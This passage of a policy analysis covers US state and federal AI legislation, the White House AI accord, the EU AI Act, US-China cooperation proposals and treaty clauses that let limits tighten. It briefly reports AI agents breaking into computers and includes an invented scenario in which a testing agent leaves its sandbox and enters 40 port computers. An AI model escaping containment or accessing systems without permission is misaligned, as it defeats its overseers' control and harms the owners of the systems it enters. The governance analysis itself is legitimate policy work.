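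Illinois then revived outside audits, one of the duties lost with SB 1047. Rising alarm is part of the reason states acted. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says that recent breaches by AI agents helped prompt the wave of state laws. But alarm doesn't explain why legislators in one state after another chose such similar duties.

Other states retreated or failed to act. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI used in decisions about things like jobs and housing. In May 2026 it replaced that law with one that mainly requires giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI and the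 US Justice Department had sued over the original law, but no court had ruled.

A Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader, and it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

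### A federal minimum or a federal maximum

Federal pre-emption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can write the national rule as a floor, a minimum that states may exceed, or as a ceiling, a maximum that they may not exceed.

Suppose state A has no rule, state B has a rule of strictness 4 and state C has one of strictness 8. A developer that offers the same model in all three states has to satisfy state C's rule, because it is the strictest.

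| Federal law | State A | State B | State C | What a nationwide developer must meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Ban on state rules, with no federal duties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duties of strictness 5, as a maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Duties of strictness 5, as a minimum | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

The federal maximum raises protection in A and B but reduces the developer's overall duties. The federal minimum leaves those duties where state C had set them, so companies that want one national rulebook gain little from it. If no state had gone above 5, the maximum would have raised standards everywhere as soon as it passed, but it would do harm later if states could no longer respond to new dangers.

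The campaign for pre-emption began in 2025 with a proposal like the one in the table's second row, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

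By June the proposals offered states federal rules for developers in return for limits on state regulation. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI systems for three years. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and submit to an audit every six months, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. These federal requirements would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

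People disagreed about whether the draft bipartisan AI bill would broaden existing limits. The office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the bill's sponsor, said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would turn the leading state laws into nationwide standards. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping pre-emption of state laws would make it do more harm than good as written.

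State laws have probably made pre-emption harder to pass. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, said in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. But as more states pass different laws, companies have more reason to want one national rule. Congress has faced the same choice between a federal minimum and a federal maximum for privacy rules. It has repeatedly failed to pass a comprehensive privacy law, according to Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground*.

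### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It sets out four layers of control for each company:

- monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and keep them from hacking other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
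- have an external auditor or evaluator assess them independently;
- appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force and no penalties. When asked whether it was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding." A former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies objects, in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. He also finds the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments. Its wording is slightly firmer than he suggests, since the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) ends by saying the companies "are committed to doing this". But each company still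 decides what counts as "robust internal controls".

On legislation, the accord says only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone much further. He wanted the law to cover every American frontier developer and require outside audits and evaluators permanently inside the companies, and he wanted development to slow until safeguards caught up. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that the accord does not mention slowing down and summarised its meaning as "We agree not to be regulated." Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

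The circumstances fit the forestalling model reasonably well, since the companies faced a serious threat of regulation and signed an accord that required little of them. Crowell & Moring note that many developers already had internal safety teams. On the day of the signing, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). But Johnson had already been calling for voluntary commitments, so the accord may not have changed his position.

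The pledge could also make a later law easier to pass. A company that has endorsed external audits will find it harder to argue that such audits are unworkable. The signatories have also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks this may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Companies that fear such suits might prefer a law that specifies what they must do.

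### The federal bill after the elections

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Like SB 53, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but a federal official would set minimum requirements for the framework. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the largest developers would also have to give a licensed outside body access to their records at any time. If that body decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

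The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, provisionally for up to 45 days or by a final order for 90. A final order could be renewed only after a new finding of danger. This power is the closest the bill comes to a general limit, but it would stop only one model in an emergency, and the developer could still train another.

Two provisions in the July version could also make the rules harder to broaden later. One makes these orders the only way any federal body may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The other lets the federal official raise the thresholds for coverage but mentions no power to lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would apparently have to pass a new law to cover those models.

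The July bill would also have barred states from imposing new developer duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. A state cap on training would not obviously fall into any of those three categories, though courts would have to decide.

In November Democrats won both houses of Congress. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that turns the maximum into a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues also cite a Politico report that the new version adds audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed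 to the changes.

The accord evidently did not persuade Trahan to stop at voluntary controls. But Trump, who signed the accord, can still veto a law. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, so overriding a veto would take at least 11 more senators and up to 31 more representatives. At a panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, expected a comprehensive law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If Trump vetoes the bill and cites the accord as a reason, that will be much stronger evidence that the accord blocks broader limits than anything said at the signing.

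Partial laws have not stopped legislators from proposing general limits either. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several related proposals from current and incoming members. Their sponsors were responding to a year of AI incidents, and there is little sign that the state laws prompted these proposals.

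### Growth and retreat in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act widened before it became law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered particular uses of AI and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added such rules after ChatGPT appeared. The final act of 2024 bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring and policing. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. The Commission can restrict a general-purpose model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

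The EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. An amending law delayed most of the duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rest from August 2027 to August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the same law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, starting in December 2026.

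The delay helped the many companies that build or use high-risk systems, while hardly anyone would publicly defend the material that the new bans cover. Counting prohibitions would show the act growing in 2026, although its most expensive duties had just been postponed. Neither change brought a general limit closer. The rules on general-purpose models are more relevant to such a limit because the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold as technology develops, without a new act.

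The AI Act is also largely a maximum, since member states cannot add their own restrictions on AI systems unless it specifically allows them. A maximum can be stricter than anything most of the states it binds would have passed alone, and the AI Act is stricter in some respects than California's law.

### Why national laws are easier to tighten

Domestic laws, and to a large extent EU laws, avoid the enforcement problem that makes treaties difficult. A developer that breaks SB 53 faces fines of up to $1 million per violation and cannot escape the law without giving up business in California. Legislators can also tighten the law without a rival's consent. The speed with which American states added legal duties after 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how quickly an agreement between Washington and Beijing might grow.

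National rules are also easier to weaken. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement by executive order, and Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before the main requirements took effect.

A national law can still supply something an international agreement needs. Triolo thought the US-China incident channel would depend on domestic laws that make companies report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act would require American developers to report these incidents to one federal official, who could pass relevant reports to Beijing. China would need an equivalent rule before Washington could expect the same in return.

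## The dispute over starting narrow on AI, and the problem of speed

Most published plans for US-China cooperation on AI begin with a small step. Their authors disagree about whether that step should lead to limits later, and some want to make sure it doesn't. Campaigners for a general limit worry that AI may improve faster than governments can move from one agreement to the next.

### Small first steps, with different aims

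The most cautious plan comes from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that specialists from both governments meet regularly to compare how they test models for a short list of dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The two sides would not trade concessions. They write that the two sides might "eventually" discuss red lines, once some trust has returned, but that the talks should not aim at a binding treaty "or even shared norms". Any global forum that grew out of the talks should stay "rigidly non-regulatory".

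They offer the 2024 nuclear understanding as a model. In their account, neither country's restraint depended on the other's, and officials negotiated only when and where to announce it. Such understandings are easy to reach, but by Kydd's reasoning they do little to build trust, because each side is only doing what it would have done anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander think trust has to come before red lines.

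Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) also proposes starting with methods for testing models. He thinks the talks have a better chance than those in Geneva in 2024 because Chinese researchers now take extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for such risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. But Singer rejects a "grand bargain" on AI competition, and he would not let either side reveal how it gets models to disclose sensitive data. His exchange would therefore stop well short of letting foreign specialists examine an unreleased model.

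Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, expects a narrow start to lead to broader cooperation. Writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk before the September summit, Kimmel proposed a working group that "begins with low-cost information sharing" and "ratchets up" into technical and political cooperation. Kimmel also asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for feasibility and value. Seven were former US officials with experience of formal talks with China, and six took part in unofficial dialogues on AI safety. The former officials thought only nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software had a better than even chance of progress. They were less optimistic than the other group about nearly every topic, though the sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts.

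Kimmel's own examples show how a first step can fail to lead to broader agreements. In 2015 Xi promised that China would not steal commercial secrets by hacking, but the promise depended on each government's "intent", which neither trusted the other to judge. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to call on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel adds that either government might want talks to look responsible or to delay binding rules, which would be forestalling by a government instead of a company. Kimmel replies that the two countries still share risks worth discussing. That is a good reason to hold the talks, but not a reason to expect them to broaden.

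Chinese scholars have mostly favoured limited steps too. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposed inviting Britain, France and Russia to adopt the nuclear understanding, then extending it to other strategic weapons. Britain and France had already made the same commitment, so Russia would be the important addition. Sun suggested that unofficial dialogues first work out which other weapons to cover. Six months later Bessent described an understanding covering major military operations generally, which goes further than Sun had proposed. Even so, governments could keep adding uses that require human control without ever restricting how companies train models.

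Sun's colleague Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposes emergency contact points that could develop into a fuller system for crises. She has called a sweeping framework "unrealistic", according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The newsletter also quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules the United States had written alone. Bessent's plan to export American best practices through the dialogue may therefore make the dialogue harder to expand.

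### The case against signing

The R Street Institute welcomes talks and a crisis channel, but it warns that they could "drift toward enforceable limits on AI". It fears the ratchet that Kimmel hopes for. Its evidence is that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. These cases are weak evidence of how often talks lead to limits, because they leave out the talks that never did. American and Chinese officers, for example, have been discussing accidents at sea since 1998 without limiting either navy.

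R Street's argument about verification is better. It says AI has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage, which inspectors could measure, because a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do, and a lawful research programme looks just like an unlawful one. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors count chips instead. One H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can see its power lines and waste heat.

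Counting chips largely answers R Street's warning about secret cheating for the biggest training runs, but Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that would make dangerous models cheaper to build. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to monitor them. R Street's warning still applies to the research ban, because a state could hide a small research group much more easily than a data centre.

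### Aiming at a general limit

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once such a model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as anyone who might train another, which requires more intrusive inspection. They also prefer a global agreement from the start. If the United States paused alone, they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

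Yet Scher and colleagues accept a gradual route, because governments do not currently want the full treaty. Their first stage would differ from the Brookings plan's. Both countries would start tracking chips, declare some of what they found and pay for research into verification. A training cap would need all of this, and regular meetings about test methods would leave most of it undone.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 has a broad aim but makes a modest request. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, and by September the total had passed 1,300 and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories say that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They ask Washington to support an international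 effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a pause. The signatories left the tools undefined, which probably made the letter easier to sign.

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests how a narrow agreement could include a general limit from the beginning. The two governments would define a "genuine security threat", a phrase taken from Chinese state television, and agree to slow development in response to one. They would start with a narrow definition and expand it later. Suppose they began with models that can break out of a test environment and attack other computers. They could then add models that can help design a biological weapon, without a separate negotiation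 over whether to slow down.

This has a clearer route to a general limit than the other small first steps, but that would also make it harder to sign. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That could mean Washington would reconsider if Beijing were willing to pause, or only that Washington did not expect to have to reconsider. The two governments have since promised an incident channel, which was another of the think tank's proposals.

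No prominent author seems to have argued that a narrow AI treaty would distract governments from a general one. The closest argument is a complaint about research and campaigning from ControlAI, a group that wants superintelligence banned. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* calls existing plans inadequate because they deal with only part of the problem. Its main example is METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. ControlAI objects that a test may find a danger without obliging anyone to act on it. The group instead asks legislators in each country to ban the development of superintelligence, with an international agreement to enforce the ban.

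The plan's originator goes further in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, saying that partial projects have "consistently diverted resources" from telling politicians about the risk of extinction. The essay cites the support of 112 British lawmakers for ControlAI's campaign as evidence that directness works. One critic replied that only about 35 of them sat in the 650-member House of Commons, and that signing a statement is much easier than passing a law. The originator answered that the goal was "an incremental sequence" of public political acts, each harder than the last. So ControlAI is also working step by step, but it asks for stronger commitments to the same broad aim instead of starting with an easier subject.

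A commenter on *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* argues that treaties usually start with a shared goal and that negotiators settle the details later. The Vienna Convention on ozone began this way, and strict controls followed. However, a broad start can stall as easily as a narrow one. The Bletchley Declaration also recognised a general danger, but its signatories never agreed on the shared risk thresholds that were supposed to come next.

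China's position also makes it harder to begin with a general limit. *Local detours on a narrow path* concluded that an earlier ControlAI treaty proposal would probably struggle in China because it made unrealistic assumptions about how a one-party state works. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is more hopeful and quotes Xi's call in July for measures to "forestall loss of control". But Kimmel warns that when Chinese leaders call for "secure and controllable" AI, they may mean protecting domestic technology from foreigners.

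### Nine doublings in three years

The parties to the Montreal Protocol first widened it substantially after almost three years, and added HFCs after 29. The comprehensive nuclear test ban came 33 years after the first partial one. If AI agreements expanded that slowly, the technology could change beyond recognition between steps.

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, used a stricter threshold of 80 per cent and estimated that this length doubles every 4.2 months. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, gave a doubling time of "roughly every four months". At that rate, task length would double nine times in three years, a 512-fold increase. If models could complete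 16-hour tasks at the start, they could complete tasks of about 8,200 hours at the end, or roughly four years of full-time work.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR calculated it as 89 days using data since 2024 and about 196 days using the full series since 2019.

| Time between agreements | Example | Growth at 89 days | Growth at 4 months | Growth at 196 days |
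|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Talks behind the 2024 nuclear understanding | 17 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| 2 years | From that understanding to Shenzhen | About 300 times | 64 times | 13 times |
| 3 years | Roughly, Montreal to London | About 5,000 times | 512 times | 48 times |

The one-year figure comes from CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), which says the nuclear statement took "a year of grinding diplomacy". At the slowest rate in the table, task length would grow in three years from 16 hours to about 770, or four to five months of work. That is still a big change, but governments could more plausibly keep up with it.

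Nobody can yet check whether the fast trend is continuing. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tasks are not suited to measuring that range. In March it had also corrected its method, which cut the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Projecting the trend over the 29 years between Montreal and Kigali would have no practical meaning, since four months per doubling would give 87 doublings.

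Task length is not a measure of danger either, because a model that can work alone for 500 times as long is not necessarily 500 times as dangerous. The danger might arrive suddenly with one particular ability. An agreement depends on whether governments can restrict that ability before a company builds it, and they can't learn that from how fast task length doubles.

Rapid AI progress also weakens general limits. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so does the size of the clusters that inspectors have to watch. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty starts at 16 H100 chips, so after three years at that rate without restrictions on research, inspectors would have to watch single chips to keep the same control.

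Fast progress favours going straight for a general limit only if governments would then adopt one sooner. Suppose a direct campaign has an 8 per cent chance of winning a limit within three years and a 15 per cent chance within ten. Starting narrow has only a 4 per cent chance within three years but a 40 per cent chance within ten. Let d be the probability that a limit has to arrive within three years to be useful, and assume that otherwise ten years is soon enough. The chance of getting a limit in time is then

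direct: 8d + 15(1 − d) = 15 − 7d per cent

narrow first: 4d + 40(1 − d) = 40 − 36d per cent.

Starting narrow is better unless d is above about 0.86. But if starting narrow has only a 16 per cent chance of producing a limit within ten years, the direct campaign is better whenever d is above 0.2. Someone who doubts that narrow agreements lead to broader limits therefore needs much less confidence in fast progress to reject them.

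Governments could pursue narrow and broader agreements at once, as Scher and colleagues propose, if they have enough people. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives reason to doubt that they do. It says that in both countries, the people who can evaluate frontier models are usually not the ones with authority. It also predicts that the new dialogue will take at least one or two years and that Bessent's small staff will be stretched. A narrow agreement could delay later negotiations if it occupied the few existing specialists, or shorten them if it trained more.

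### Incidents as triggers

The usual reply to the argument from speed is that a frightening incident can make countries agree in months on what would otherwise take years. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, for example, was signed less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. But Asia Society thinks AI will have no "Trinity Moment" (Trinity was the first nuclear test, in 1945), because private companies improve the technology continuously and sell it for many purposes.

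The events of 2026 are a fair test of the reply. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for restarting talks between Washington and Beijing, which had not held talks on AI for almost two years. About five weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue. The break-in at Hugging Face came in July, and in September the two governments promised an incident channel. That promise came less than six months after the Mythos announcement, or about one and a half doublings at the fast rate.

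The US government moved faster when it acted alone. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, on 9 June. On 12 June the government restricted foreign access to both models under its export rules, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. According to Fortune (2026), the suspension lasted several weeks, and OpenAI later had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions show that a government can hold back a frontier model within days, but not that it would accept a lasting limit, since officials later lifted the controls on Fable 5.

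The July incidents put a slowdown on the political agenda. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among AI leaders that one might soon be needed, although no company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. In September, two months after the break-in, Bessent ruled out a pause. So alarm seems to have hastened a narrow agreement without producing a general limit. The two presidents had already decided in May to hold talks, so the break-in cannot explain that decision, but it may explain why the talks led to a channel for incidents.

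Incidents tend to produce rules about whatever has just gone wrong. Fallout from an American test led to a treaty that moved testing underground, and a promise to report incidents came after AI agents broke into computers. An incident is more likely to lead to a general limit if the speed of development caused it, or if officials already have a limit drafted. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty partly so that leaders would have something to adopt once they were alarmed.

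Some incidents would make agreement harder. Xiao warns that one government could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack. The Hugging Face case carried little of that risk because the agents and their target both belonged to US-based companies. Xiao counts it as an argument for cooperation, since an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain the agents. If an American agent shut down a Chinese hospital, the two governments might negotiate quickly, or Beijing might not answer the phone, as it did not in 2023.

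## Treaty clauses that permit or prevent growth

Governments that cannot negotiate a new AI treaty every year can include procedures for changing the first one in its text. Whether those procedures work depends largely on who can propose a change, who can block it, and what happens if nobody acts.

| Change | Who can start it | Who can stop it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol: tighten a limit | Any party | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | Cuts already scheduled still take effect |
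| Montreal Protocol: add a substance | Any party | More than a third of those voting; any state can decline to ratify | The substance stays uncontrolled |
| Montreal Protocol: stricter national rules | Any party, alone | No other party | The treaty's minimum applies |
| CORSIA: change the formula | ICAO's Council, after a review every three years | The Council, by recommending nothing, or the Assembly | The formula stays the same until 2035 |
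| EU carbon price: cover more flights | The European Commission, after a dated test | The Commission, Parliament or the member governments | The exemption ends and the wider law applies |
| Weapons convention: add a protocol | Any party | Any party | The weapon has no protocol |

### The wording compared

A single article of the Montreal Protocol covers adjustments, new substances and stricter national rules. UNEP publishes both the current wording, in *Article 2*, and the 1987 wording. An adjustment needs separate majorities of developing and developed countries. Only about fifty parties count as developed, so roughly twenty-five of them could block an adjustment that every developing country supported. The expert assessments behind each adjustment fall due whether or not any government wants one.

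The procedure for adding new substances seems to have become more demanding since 1987. Under the original text, a decision to add a substance would take effect if two-thirds of the parties voting accepted it. The present text omits that rule and refers only to the amendment procedure in the Vienna Convention, under which each state chooses whether to ratify.

Paragraph 11 provides that "Parties may take more stringent measures than those required by this Article". A government that wants to go further does not need the other parties' consent, and its opponents cannot cite the treaty's weaker limit as a legal objection. They might still have a legal objection under another treaty, such as a trade agreement.

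ICAO's members rejected a clause of this kind. In 2013, its executive committee removed draft wording that would have let states apply their own market measures to flights to and from other countries, according to African Aerospace's *EU's controversial emissions tax is nailed by new Resolution*. The Assembly later adopted the "only global" wording and repeated it in ICAO's *Resolution A42 22 CORSIA* in 2025.

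ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 17* (2025) records that IATA wanted CORSIA established as the only market-based measure of any kind for international aviation, while European governments co-sponsored a different paper that supported it as the only *global* one. The word "global" meant they could accept the wording and keep a regional price. They had also formally notified ICAO of differences between CORSIA and their own system, partly to protect their "future policy prerogatives", according to a recital in the European Union's 2023 directive. But the committee cited the "only global" wording when it objected to taxes on flights, so the word "global" gives limited protection in an argument.

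CORSIA has a scheduled review, but the resolution sets no standard that the scheme must meet. The Council has to consider improvements that would support the Paris Agreement, but it doesn't have to recommend any. It must also decide what would trigger safeguards against an "inappropriate economic burden" on aviation. The resolution has no equivalent clause for tightening the formula if it proves too weak.

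The European Union's directive sets a standard for CORSIA by testing its ambition and participation. It gave ICAO's Assembly until the end of 2025 to strengthen the scheme, which in practice meant one session. However, the legislators qualified the Commission's duty to propose a wider carbon price if CORSIA failed. The Commission had to make a proposal only "where appropriate", and had to include departing flights only "as appropriate". This allowed it to propose the narrower extension it published in July.

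The expiry date is firmer than the duty to propose a law. If Parliament and the member governments pass nothing, the exemption ends on 31 December 2026 and the carbon price applies to most flights in both directions, which is more than the failed test requires. Airline, airport and aerospace associations therefore had to ask the Commission not to let the exemption lapse (Brussels Signal, 2026). Under CORSIA's rules, supporters of a stricter scheme have to ask for action.

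Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers different weapons in separate protocols, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state can join by accepting two of these protocols, and a new protocol binds only the states that accept it. This should make the convention easy to widen, because governments can add a weapon without reopening the rules on any other.

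But the parties decide by consensus whether to negotiate a protocol. This let a few states deny more than 100 others a mandate on autonomous weapons in November 2026, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cites *The Guardian*.

### Similar clauses in AI drafts

Some proposed AI agreements already include ways to change their terms. Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft treaty would let a technical body revise its limits on training. This appears to require more of governments than the Montreal Protocol does, because the ozone panels only advise. It also suits AI better, because a fixed threshold on computation would soon be out of date.

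Finke's 2026 proposal for a fixed-term pause relies on a new organisation to set the conditions for resuming development. If the organisation had not agreed on those conditions by the end of the term, a treaty that expired would favour governments that wanted to resume, while one that continued would favour governments that wanted to wait. Drafters should choose between these outcomes openly, because a government that likes the default has little reason to help the organisation reach agreement.

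The Center for American Progress proposes starting with a narrow definition of a security threat and expanding it over time. The clause that says who decides on each expansion deserves the hardest negotiation, because the definition could stay narrow for decades if both governments have to agree each time.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a national bill, has a threshold clause that would let a federal official exempt models from the law but not bring smaller ones under it. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is better in one respect because, like the Montreal Protocol, it lets parties give more protection than it requires.

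### One agreement, written two ways

The United States and China have not published detailed terms for their incident channel, so both versions below are invented. Each is an agreement between two states, A and B, that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Clause | Version likely to stay fixed | Version able to grow |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | Each government reports an AI incident that it judges to have caused serious harm in the other's territory. | Each government reports, within 72 hours of learning of it, any incident in which an AI system enters ten or more computers in the other's territory without permission. |
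| Technical panel | Officials meet when both governments consider it useful. | Four specialists from each country examine every report. Each year they publish a count and say whether reporting alone is an adequate response. If they disagree, they publish both opinions. |
| Review date | The governments may review the agreement at any time. | The governments review the threshold by 1 January 2029, using the panel's findings. |
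| Default on failure | The agreement continues unchanged until both governments amend it. | If the governments have not agreed on a threshold by that date, it falls from ten computers to one. Either may leave on six months' notice. |
| Stricter rules | This agreement is the only measure that either government will apply to such incidents. | Either government may adopt stricter rules on AI, alone or with other countries. |

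Suppose that in March 2028 a company in state A is testing an agent that looks for faults in software. Over a weekend the agent leaves its test environment and enters 40 computers at a port in state B. It copies shipping schedules but damages nothing. The company discovers this on Monday, stops the agent and tells its government the same day.

Under the fixed version, officials in state A ask whether the harm was serious. Because the ships sailed on time, they decide it was not and send no report. In June the port finds the intrusion and suspects state A's intelligence service. State B asks for a meeting, which state A can refuse. State B then drafts a law requiring foreign AI agents to have a licence before they connect to its ports, and state A replies that this would breach the agreement. State B can drop the law, break the agreement or try to renegotiate it with state A, which is content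 with the present terms.

Under the version that can grow, state A has until Thursday to report, because 40 computers is well over the threshold. The panel asks for the company's records and finds that the agent had entered three computers at each of two other firms in February. Nobody had reported those cases because each involved fewer than ten computers. In its annual report, the panel describes all three intrusions and concludes that reporting did nothing to prevent them.

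At the review, state B proposes a threshold of one computer and state A wants to keep ten. They fail to agree, so the threshold falls to one on 1 January 2029, and state A would then have to report any intrusion like those in February. State B can pass its licensing law in the meantime without breaching the treaty.

Like the real channel, the draft still needs domestic reporting laws. Only the duty to report grows automatically. A cap on training would need a new agreement, although the panel's finding would make it harder for officials to claim that the channel had solved the problem. The governments could also borrow the structure of the weapons convention and make incident reporting the first protocol, with room for later ones on testing or training. They could then add protocols without reopening the reporting rules, but either government could still refuse a new one.

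### Would a powerful state sign the second version?

A government that expects stricter rules to do it more harm than good will be wary of a clause that introduces them automatically. Suppose state A gets a benefit of 3 a year from the reports it receives, and the lower threshold would require unwanted disclosures that do it 2 a year in harm. It still gains 1 a year by staying, so the default works. If the harm were 5 a year, state A would lose 2 a year by staying, so it would leave. A default can therefore tighten the agreement only until the more reluctant government would do better outside it.

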